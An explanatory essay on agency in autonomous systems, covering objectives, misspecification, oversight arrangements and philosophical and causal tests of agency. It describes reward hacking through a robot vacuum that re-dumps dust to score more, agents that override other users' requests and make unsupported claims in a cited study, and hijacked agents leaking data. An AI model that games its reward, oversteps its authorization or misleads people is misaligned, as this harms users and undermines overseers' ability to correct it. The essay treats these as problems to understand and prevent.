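# Machine agency in autonomous systems: when algorithmic logic departs from human needs

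## Agents, objectives and oversight: the basic ideas

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include thermostats, robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars, the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed, and AI models that write and run software. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human intervention, and it can vary even within one machine. A car may steer itself on a motorway and return control to the driver in town.

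Each such system has an objective, meaning the quantity or goal that people build, train or tell it to pursue. Problems arise when the objective differs from what the people concerned need. A system can do exactly what its designers specified and still leave people worse off, and with less supervision the harm can continue for longer before anyone notices. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have all written about this problem, sometimes using the same word, such as "agent", to mean different things.

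### Two meanings of "agent"

In AI research and much of philosophy, an agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A mouse looking for food qualifies, but whether a thermostat does is disputed. In law and commerce, an agent is someone who acts for another, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. The person or organisation the agent acts for is called the principal, which an agent in the first sense need not have.

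No technical definition of "AI agent" is widely accepted, according to *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 67 systems available at the end of 2024. The survey instead uses four properties, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: it can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to get there, it affects the world with little or no human mediation, it acts as if pursuing a particular objective, and it can solve a problem by making a plan and executing it step by step. The phrase "as if" leaves open whether anything inside the system counts as a goal.

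Many AI products now combine the technical and legal meanings of "agent", at least in the role people give them. A company sells a program that pursues goals, and the customer uses it as a representative, to answer letters or buy groceries. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared a difficulty with such machines to one of the problems of slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to be useful and wholly obedient, but Wiener held that nobody can have both in full.

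Even a loyal agent serves only its own user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in four simulated everyday settings, including a shared budget and a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Because the users were also simulated, the experiment does not measure how often this happens in real offices and households, but it does show that "what people want" may not be what any one person wants.

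### From a need to a behaviour

People turn a need into a request, a designer or a training process turns the request into an objective, and the system turns the objective into behaviour. Part of the original need can be lost at each step. The robot vacuum, a standard example in AI textbooks, illustrates this clearly.

Suppose the owner of a flat has asthma and needs clean air, but asks for a clean floor. A vacuum with a poor filter can leave the floor spotless while blowing the finest dust back into the room, so it fully meets his request and he still coughs. The motor also wakes the tenant downstairs at midnight, who needs sleep but had no chance to make a request.

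The manufacturer cannot easily measure "a clean floor", so it rewards the robot for each gram of dust that passes the intake. Grams of dust are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The proxy works well enough during ordinary cleaning, but it fails if the robot can open its own bin. Suppose the flat holds 30 grams of dust and a full clean takes an hour. Over two hours, a robot that cleans once and returns to its dock scores 30. A robot that spends the second hour emptying its bin onto the floor and sucking up the dust again, once every ten minutes, collects the same 30 grams six more times and scores 210. Researchers call this kind of error in the stated objective "misspecification".

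Even if the manufacturer corrects the score so that the robot loses a point for every gram it puts back, the robot can still behave wrongly. If all the test flats had dust only along the walls, it may have learned to follow walls because that earned full marks. In a home where a dog sheds hair in the middle of the carpet, the same robot will keep circling the edges. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The objective was correct, but the robot learned a different goal in training, which shows only in new situations. Simpler failures, such as a dirty sensor, also occur at this stage.

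The owners of the bin-tipping robot and the wall-following robot see much the same thing, a machine that never stops and a dirty carpet. A better score fixes the bin-tipping but not the wall-following, which requires more varied test flats. Neither change will help the man with asthma, who has to ask for something else.

Wiener gave the example of a factory programmed to maximize bottle production, whose owner may be bankrupted by unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. His graver example was a machine that learns to conduct a war from a war game. If the game's rules for victory do not match what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points but destroy the country. He warned that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

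Wiener addressed that warning to people who use machines they cannot efficiently interfere with once started, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. When someone can intervene, a bad objective is a nuisance they can correct. The bottle factory ran slowly enough for its owner to halt the line on any day of those six months, but he didn't have the information to know that he should.

### Three ways of choosing an action

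A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In the oldest kind of autonomous system, an engineer writes the whole policy by hand as a fixed control rule. A thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A simple robot vacuum drives straight until it bumps into something, then turns through a random angle. Neither device contains any measure of success; the objective exists only in the engineer's plans. More elaborate fixed rules involve calculation. The simplest game-playing machines Wiener described give fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and mobility, work out a total for each legal move, and play the move with the highest total. Opponents found these machines rigid. An engineer can read and alter a fixed rule, but the rule will not adapt when circumstances change.

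Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, leaves the policy to trial and error. The engineer writes only a reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour during training. At each step the system registers its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, which engineers commonly write as

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

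where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At first the robot moves more or less at random. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy, run after run, so that actions which led to high totals become more likely. The policy that comes out may be very skilful, and nobody wrote it. Nor does anything in the procedure refer to what the engineer meant by the score. Once the vacuum has stumbled on tipping out its bin, the algorithm reinforces the habit, since 210 is more than 30.

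The learning machines that Wiener knew used an earlier, related method. A draughts program periodically stopped playing to work out which weights best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat their programmers. They remained clumsy in the endgame because most used the same strategy throughout the game, and a strategy suited to a crowded board works less well when few pieces remain.

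A language-model agent consists of a language model and a second program, the scaffold, which connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop. The model has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next, and further training makes it follow instructions, but by itself it only produces text. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes out an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold executes the command and adds the result to the text, from which the model produces the next action. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an explainer by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes test runs of this form, which continue over many steps up to a limit on time and on the amount of text.

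The objective of a language-model agent is harder to identify. Part of it is the user's instruction, which is given in ordinary words rather than as a formula. The rest is a set of tendencies the model acquired in training, which nobody can look up the way they can look up a reward function. An instruction also seldom lists every permissible step, so the model has to fill the gaps. Much then depends on the agent's authorization, which is the range of actions the principal has allowed it to take. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy an inbox may not have authorized it to delete any emails.

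These agents now do long pieces of work, some of it without human direction. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents of the AI company Anthropic that spent 28.7 hours on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. No researcher steered them, though they started from a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that earlier work had already proved. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic's rival OpenAI finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Under human direction, they can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

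### In the loop and on the loop

Two common arrangements let a person correct a system. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a human in the loop and a human on the loop differ in their causal role, rather than in their distance from the process, as the prepositions suggest. With a human in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs to its end. If the person falls asleep, the first process produces no decision, while the second continues. An influential scale of automation places the two roles on neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human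 approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time for a veto. Baum and Laux object that this makes a change in the kind of role the human plays look like one more small increment.

The same person can have several roles in overseeing one machine. Baum and Laux imagine a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, but chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, so people can influence the braking only beforehand, for instance by setting the brakes' sensitivity. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control. People can also review a system's records afterwards, daily or weekly, which improves later decisions but comes too late to change earlier ones.

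Being in a position to intervene is seldom enough for effective oversight. A person who clicks "approve" four hundred times in a morning formally controls whether each decision goes ahead, but Baum and Laux hold that effective oversight also requires ability, information and authority. Wiener's article explains why information is so often missing. He compared the human overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because the muscles and tendons send no signals about the body's position. Similarly, if a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, they may not know when to use a working off-switch until it is too late.

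In some systems, agents are already too fast and too numerous for people to approve every action, as was the case with Anthropic's thousand agents. Martin recounts that the company ran each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment without internet access. A classifier, itself a program, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. People had set the limits in advance, and software enforced them. This arrangement can keep pace with the agents, but it works only as well as the classifier's decisions match what people want.

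Three questions therefore apply whenever an autonomous system departs from what the people around it wanted. Is the system an agent because it pursues a goal, because it acts for a principal, or both? At what point between the human need and the system's behaviour did the departure occur? Who could have corrected the system?

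## Is a thermostat an agent? What philosophers require

A thermostat seems to fit the technical definition of an agent, since it senses the temperature and switches the heating on and off to keep a room near 20 degrees. Some philosophers accept that it is an agent, while others take the example as proof that the definition is too loose. They disagree about what a system needs in order to literally have a goal.

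Philosophers' answers are easier to compare when applied to the same three machines: a thermostat with a fixed rule, a reward-trained robot vacuum that chooses its routes on a map of the flat, and a language-model agent whose user has asked it to tidy an inbox.

### Acting for a reason

Philosophers of action usually start from people. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), held that an action is intentional if one can ask "Why?" and expect a reason in reply. A man working a pump can answer that he is filling the cistern, but a man who sneezes has no such reason to give. Donald Davidson, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), added that the reason must cause the action. For him, a reason is a desire or similar attitude, together with a belief that the action would serve it. In an example from Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a person's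 desire for coffee and belief that there is some in the cupboard cause them to open it.

Davidson held that the reason someone acts on must cause the action, because people often have more reasons than they act on. Suppose a woman visits a rich aunt whom she loves and from whom she also hopes to inherit. Either reason would justify the visit. Davidson argued that when we say she went because she loves her aunt, we mean that this reason also caused the visit.

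The best-known counterexample comes from Davidson himself, in a later essay. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement they would justify, yet he did not let go intentionally. The reason therefore has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is. The account may also be too narrow. Popa points out that if agency requires mental representations, such as a desire that represents a future cup of coffee, then animals may not qualify as agents, nor may people exercising a practised skill.

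On this account, the thermostat is not an agent. Its metal strip bends and closes a switch, and a bent strip is neither a belief nor a desire. Most philosophers in this tradition would say much the same of the vacuum. The language-model agent is harder to judge, since it can write "this newsletter is a year old, so I will archive it" before archiving the newsletter. That resembles the answer Anscombe asked for. But a model trained on human writing would tend to produce such sentences whether or not they helped cause what it does next, so Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it applies here.

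### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to what the system is made of. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, she treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

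In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett had used that term for anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes predict in this way. By 1981 he went further, claiming that if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and abundantly, the system really does have beliefs, and that having beliefs consists of nothing more than this.

The intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires, often yields predictions about people, animals and computers that no other practicable method can. Dennett saw that applying it to a lectern seems to reduce the approach to absurdity. If an observer supposes that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, the observer will correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett replied that this prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would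 not move and the observer chose its beliefs to fit.

Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth could predict people's behavior without mentioning beliefs, just as an engineer can predict a thermostat's. People would then seem to have beliefs only in the eyes of less intelligent observers. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of his fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond to all of them in the same way. Only a description of what he wants and believes shows what those movements have in common.

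Dennett himself uses the thermostat as an example. He grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, but argues that they have little content. The device has no concept of heat, since the same mechanism, with different attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines improving it step by step. It gets an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering occupants, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the machine becomes harder to use for any other job, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its internal states are about the warmth of this room. "There is no magic moment" at which it becomes a believer, and even the plain thermostat is an agent of the lowest possible grade.

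This is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the lectern, because an engineer who knows the thermostat's rule gains nothing by mentioning belief either. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. We can group them only by saying that the animal wants food. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so we don't need to mention wanting to group its responses. The language-model agent meets this condition much better than the thermostat, because it may search the inbox, write a filter or ask its user a question, and those steps are grouped by the goal of a tidy inbox.

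Ned Block described another well-known counterexample, also in 1981, in which a machine converses by looking up each reply in an immense table of sensible conversations. The intentional stance would predict the machine's behavior well, though looking up an entry takes no understanding. A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build the table because the number of possible conversations grows far too fast, so any compact machine that performs as well must do something other than look up answers.

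### Definitions for software

In the 1990s computer scientists had a more practical concern: how an agent differs from any other program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared about ten definitions and tried several on a payroll program. A leading textbook defined an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Every program meets this definition if receiving input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting.

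Franklin and Graesser looked for what people, animals, mobile robots and software agents have in common. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on that environment over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because the payslips it prints do not normally change its next input. It also runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on command is typically ruled out for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the writer types may well be an agent. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

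The thermostat meets every condition, and Franklin and Graesser accept it as an agent, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They would also have to accept the float in a toilet cistern, which senses the water level, closes a valve, and so changes the level it senses next. Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful, and suggest narrowing it with further properties such as learning or mobility.

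Their test does clarify the case of the language model. By itself, the model resembles the payroll program, because it takes in one text, produces another and stops. An agent runs the model in a loop, so its actions change what it reads next. Once it has archived a message, for example, the next list of messages it reads is shorter.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that the question "Is it an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies a level of abstraction. Their companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, defines a level of abstraction as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A wine taster and a buyer describe the same bottle for different purposes, so the taster's level includes acidity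 and bouquet, while the buyer's includes the supplier and the price.

At the chosen level, an agent must satisfy three criteria:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Suppose we can observe only the room temperature and the position of the switch. The thermostat is then interactive, but it does nothing without a stimulus and its rule never changes, so it is not an agent. Now add a hidden timer that turns the heating on at six every morning. An occupant who cannot see the timer sees the heating come on without a stimulus, so the thermostat is autonomous at his level of observation. It is not autonomous for the electrician who opens the case, because he can see that the timer supplies the stimulus.

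Whether a system seems adaptable also depends on what the observer can see. The vacuum's owner sees it change its routes as it maps the flat, but an engineer reading the program sees one unchanging procedure for building maps. The user of the language-model agent sees it drop an approach that failed, but someone who could see all the text the model receives and all the numbers inside it would find the same fixed calculation at every step.

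Because agency here depends on the observer, one could object that anything counts as an agent when viewed in the right way. Floridi and Sanders reply that a level of abstraction can be criticized for how well it suits its purpose. A more serious problem is that none of their three criteria requires a goal, so a program that scrambled its own rules at random would satisfy them all. Popa also recounts the philosopher Deborah Johnson's objection that this level of abstraction leaves out the people who designed the machine and the social setting in which it works.

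### Norms of its own

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde took living cells as their model in *Defining Agency* (2009). In the loose form that Popa quotes, an agent is distinguishable from its environment, does something by itself there, and does so according to a goal or norm. All three machines could meet those conditions. The full account is much stricter, because it requires the system to define its own individuality rather than have an observer draw its boundary. The system must also be the active source of its interactions with the environment, which they call interactional asymmetry, and must regulate those interactions by norms that arise from its own organisation.

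A bacterium meets all of these requirements. Its chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together, and it swims towards the sugar it needs to keep this process going. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, whatever anyone else thinks. The chief argument for the account is that it explains what makes a goal the system's own. The bacterium's goals are its own because it ceases to exist if it fails by its own standard often enough.

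Nothing comparable happens to a thermostat in a cold room. The robot vacuum comes a little closer when it returns to its dock before the battery runs out, but recharging does not build or repair it. It is unclear whether the language-model agent's boundary encloses only the model or also the software that runs the loop, and tidying an inbox does not help keep either in existence.

A hunger striker is a hard case for this view because he is clearly an agent, yet he acts on a norm that threatens his survival. Defenders can answer that a living person sustains commitments and habits as well as a body, and that these persist because he keeps acting on them. But if a political conviction can be a person's own norm without serving the body, it is harder to explain why a tendency that a machine acquires in training could never be the machine's own norm.

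### Accounts written for AI

In *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), Patrick Butlin asked whether systems that learn from reward can act for reasons. He argued that such systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Some also use a model of their environment to predict what each available action would lead to, then evaluate the results and choose accordingly. Butlin argued that one may reasonably call this acting for reasons. The prediction plays the role of a belief and the evaluation plays the role of a desire, and together they cause the choice.

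On this view, a vacuum that has merely acquired the habit of turning left at the sofa has minimal agency, while one that compares routes on its map before setting off arguably acts for reasons. A sceptic might object that early draughts programs also calculated a score for each legal move, and that few people would say those programs acted for reasons. The thermostat neither learns nor looks ahead. Language-model agents are harder to classify, because they learn mostly by predicting text and only partly from reward. They often write out a plan before acting, but this counts as looking ahead only if the plan guides what they do.

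Other philosophers have stopped looking for a single threshold. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) summarises Leonard Dung's approach, which describes each system by an agency profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, meaning the ability to act for reasons. A profile is useful because a system can have some of these properties without the others. A thermostat runs for years without help but does not plan. A chess program can plan many moves ahead, though it affects nothing beyond the board. However, their profiles do not establish which of the two is more of an agent, or where to draw the line in a law about agents. Computer scientists have tried to supply a sharper criterion with formal tests of whether a system would act differently if its actions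 had different effects.

In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton list seven capacities that work together in an agent. An agent represents its surroundings and its options (representation) and has goals (goal-directedness). It uses both to assign an expected value to each option (expectation), then selects one (decision-making). It arranges actions into sequences and tracks them (planning and self-monitoring), and it revises its expectations when outcomes differ from them (learning). The seventh capacity, autonomy, is the degree to which the agent does all this without outside control.

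Chai and Railton argue that these capacities explain behaviour that would otherwise look like chance. A sponge larva and a grain of sand may trace similar paths through the water, but the larva is swimming towards light and looking for a place to settle. They rank a motion-sensitive light switch at the bottom, with hardly any agency, and a thermostat belongs near it. A robot vacuum that maps a room and checks the floor for dust has "some title to being an agent", though it scores low. Language-model agents score much higher. When asked to buy a cinema ticket, such an agent might look up showings, read reviews and recall the user's preferences without a prompt for each step.

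None of this requires consciousness, which Chai and Railton see little reason to attribute to existing AI agents. Their account is most open to attack here, because all seven capacities concern what a system can do. A follower of Barandiaran would object that a machine could have all seven while nothing it achieved was good or bad for it.

### Whose goals are they?

People who find the thermostat's agency absurd tend to say that the goal belongs to the owner, who wants to be warm. Popa extends this idea to AI. She distinguishes two things that engineers call autonomy, running without human intervention and acting to achieve or even set goals. She accepts that AI systems can have the second kind, but argues that the goals they pursue come from a research programme and that any goals they set themselves are sub-goals serving it.

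Popa's example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when the evidence is ambiguous it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. That policy makes sense only given the designers' aim of getting people to seek help. Reproduction in artificial life forms would also depend on human goals, since scientists might have given them the ability simply because it was cheaper than making each generation from scratch. She concludes that human goals are constitutive of AI agency, meaning that an account of what makes the machine an agent is incomplete without them.

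One reply to the view that a machine's goals are borrowed from its designer draws on Dennett, who wrote that evolution designed human beings to want what they ought to want. If an outside origin were enough to make a goal borrowed, hunger would be borrowed too. Popa can answer that a designer has interests for the goal to serve, whereas evolution has none. But even a designer's purpose does not settle whether a goal is borrowed, because a couple may have a child to take over the farm, and the child's ambitions are still the child's own. Franklin and Graesser count goals that a designer built in as part of an agent's own agenda. People specify most of the goals of current products, as when a passenger gives a driverless car a destination, but Chai and Railton treat this only as a fact about those products. Agents in nature revise their final goals as well as their plans, and nothing in the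 concept of agency prevents a machine from doing the same.

The wall-following vacuum is a harder case for Popa, whose thesis works best for machines that do what their designers intended. Nobody wanted a robot that follows walls, and when the dirt is elsewhere, following walls doesn't help achieve anything people did want, so "sub-goal" is the wrong word for it. Human goals explain why the machine exists and why it was trained, but an observer can't infer from them what it is now pursuing.

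In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, Ferreira (2026) argues that the form of an agent's agency depends on whether someone holds a mandate over it, regardless of where its goals came from. A mandate is an authorization to act on a person's behalf, which that person can revoke. A program that learns a game by playing against itself is therefore autonomous, even if engineers gave it the aim of winning, while a coding agent working for a developer is a delegate. This amounts to asking whether the machine is also an agent in the legal sense, which is often easier to answer than whose goals it has.

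Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, doubt that the philosophical concept of agency applies to AI. They argue that philosophers commonly explain actions by beliefs and desires, and that AI systems are not known to have such mental states. This argument is limited because it does not show that AI systems lack these states, and because Dennett, Franklin and Graesser, and Barandiaran and his co-authors all define agency without requiring them.

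Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer to talk about autonomy and grade systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest of their five levels, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between two paths, selects a tool, or decides whether to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. They argue that risk rises with each level because people give up more control. An inaccurate model does limited damage if it picks one wrong tool, but its errors compound over many steps. An outsider who hijacks an agent can also make it leak confidential information, and use that information against its owner or to find new victims.

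They conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", and recommend semi-autonomous ones that leave people some control. It is unclear exactly what this would prohibit. Their scale gives the top grade to any model that creates and runs new code, including an ordinary coding agent in a sandbox, but their definition would exclude that agent. Limiting autonomy also has a drawback. As Chai and Railton point out, a driverless car has to avoid a collision in less time than it takes to consult anyone. The case against full autonomy still holds whatever view of agency one takes, because it rests on what a system can do when nobody can stop it.

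In *The accountability vacuum*, an essay on the website AIhub, Medsker and Virmani (2026) object to confusing two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step. For Immanuel Kant, autonomy was a rational being's capacity to give itself the moral law. Treating the first as the second is a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for ascribing to something a property it could not possibly have, as when someone asks whether one number is heavier than another. Medsker and Virmani criticise companies that explain a failure by a system's "autonomous behaviour" and so draw attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and deployed it. They do not object to the engineers' usage itself, and none of the definitions of agency that include a thermostat credits it with a moral law.

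### What the dispute means for responsibility

Popa wants to keep human goals in the definition of AI agency largely so that people remain responsible for what AI systems do. If the mental-health program fails, she would trace responsibility to its designers and programmers, and possibly to the clinician who judged it suitable for the patient. She argues that leaving human goals out helps create the "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and it seems that no person can fairly be blamed.

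Floridi and Sanders show that one can call a machine an agent, and even a moral agent, without holding it responsible. They represent morality as a threshold on the observables. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. A program can therefore be evil without free will or mental states, though blaming it would be pointless. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

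A Canadian tribunal faced a version of this question in a case recounted by Medsker and Virmani. Jake Moffatt had followed a chatbot's incorrect advice about Air Canada's bereavement fares. The airline refused to honour the advice and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, held the airline liable for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$812. Its reasoning would apply equally to a static web page, so it did not need to decide whether the chatbot had goals. Ferreira reaches a similar result on different grounds, assigning responsibility to the principal while a mandate is in force and otherwise to the machine's current owner.

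People can therefore be responsible for what a machine does even if the machine is an agent, just as an employer often has to pay for mistakes made at work by an employee who has their own goals. The dispute matters more for finding out what went wrong. If a machine's goals are always its designers' goals, an investigator should look for a bad instruction or a badly chosen objective. But if a machine can acquire a goal that nobody had, the instruction may have been good, and the fault may lie with whoever tested the machine in too few kinds of flat.

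### The verdicts

An asterisk marks a verdict that an account's own authors gave, though Chai and Railton gave theirs for the same general kind of machine. The other verdicts follow from applying each account to the three machines.

| Account | Thermostat | Robot vacuum | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe and Davidson: acting for a reason | No | No, on the usual reading | Unsettled: it states reasons, but they may not cause its actions |
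| Dennett: the intentional stance | Yes, at the lowest grade* | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser: its own agenda, pursued over time | Yes* | Yes, if its sensors work where it is | Yes, while the loop runs |
| Floridi and Sanders: three criteria at a chosen level | No, if only temperature and switch are visible | Yes for its owner, no for an engineer who sees the program | Yes for its user, no for someone who sees the whole calculation |
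| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: norms of its own | No | No | No |
| Butlin: learning from reward and looking ahead | No | Minimal agency; acts for reasons if it compares routes in advance | Unsettled: depends on whether its plans guide its actions |
| Dung: a profile of five dimensions | Autonomous, but does not plan | Moderate goal-directedness, some planning | High on planning; acting for reasons disputed |
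| Chai and Railton: seven capacities | Hardly any agency | Yes, with a low profile* | Yes, with a much higher profile* |

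## A mouse, some cheese and a causal test for agency

Most of the philosophers' definitions include no experiment that could settle a disagreement about whether a particular machine is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the AI company DeepMind and two universities, proposes one. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

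The idea comes from Dennett, who described agents as moved by reasons. A firm sets its price to make a profit, and would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe as well as a plug. But the rock does not adjust if someone widens the pipe, so we have no reason to think it was trying to block anything.

### The mouse on the ice

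A mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left.

A causal graph represents each quantity as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Here one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. An arrow means that if an experimenter forces the first quantity to change and holds everything else fixed, the second changes too.

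The same graph would fit a clockwork mouse that always rolls to the right. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each quantity to represent the rule that produces it. The rule for the position is p, the rule for the cheese is q, and the rule for the choice is the mouse's policy. The experimenter changes one of these rules, lets the mouse discover the change over many trials, and checks whether its policy changes too.

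At the original settings, a mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. Either it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or it slips and the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance of getting the cheese is 0.70, against 0.30 for going left. If the experimenter lowers q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. If she restores q and makes the ice so slippery that p is 0.25, left is again the better choice, because the mouse will probably slide right. If she makes both changes, right is best again. The clockwork mouse rolls right in all four cases.

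The mouse's policy therefore depends on both the ice and the cheese, but this does not show which of them it cares about. To find out, the experimenter breaks the link between position and cheese, so that the mouse is equally likely to be fed wherever it ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. She can also break the link between choice and position, and the mouse then stops responding to the cheese as well, so it must have been choosing for the sake of the consequences. Repeating such experiments for every pair of variables reveals which are decisions and which are goals, without assuming either in advance.

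Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions. Among other things, the experimenter must be able to alter every rule, and every agent must learn of each change and respond with the best available policy, which no real mouse does reliably. The procedure also mistakes two agents that share a goal, such as a person and a robot, for a single agent.

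The test can still correct mistakes about a system's goals. An earlier safety analysis had proposed that a content recommender maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that engineers usually fit such models to data on past users. If people began to react differently to what they were shown, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

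### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose a landlord replaces a flat's heater with a unit that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the unit on below 19 degrees, so the room gets colder and the unit stays on. The thermostat fails the test because it does not adapt to the change. Its designers would have reversed the rule if they had known about the new unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat by itself.

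The thermostat's rule was right for the old heater, but it stopped meeting the tenant's needs when the landlord changed the heater. The landlord or an installer could correct the mismatch, but the thermostat could not, because nothing in it represents what the heater does.

The same reasoning applies to a robot vacuum trained by reward. Engineers usually freeze the policy before they sell the robot, so if someone wired its wheels backwards, it would drive away from the dust. Retraining would produce a new policy, so the robot and its training process together are an agent, but the robot alone, once sold, generally is not.

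Language-model agents are different because they can receive news about the world as text. Their trained weights may be frozen too, but a competent agent will stop pressing the archive button if a user mentions that it now deletes messages permanently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) calls this contextual adaptation and turns the causal definition into a scale. A robotic gripper that updates its grasp after failures adapts in a further way, and a person who can rethink a whole strategy ranks highest. The thermostat is not on the scale because it cannot adapt.

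### Agent or device?

An older test needs only a record of what the system did. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description consists of a goal, pursued with occasional mistakes. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

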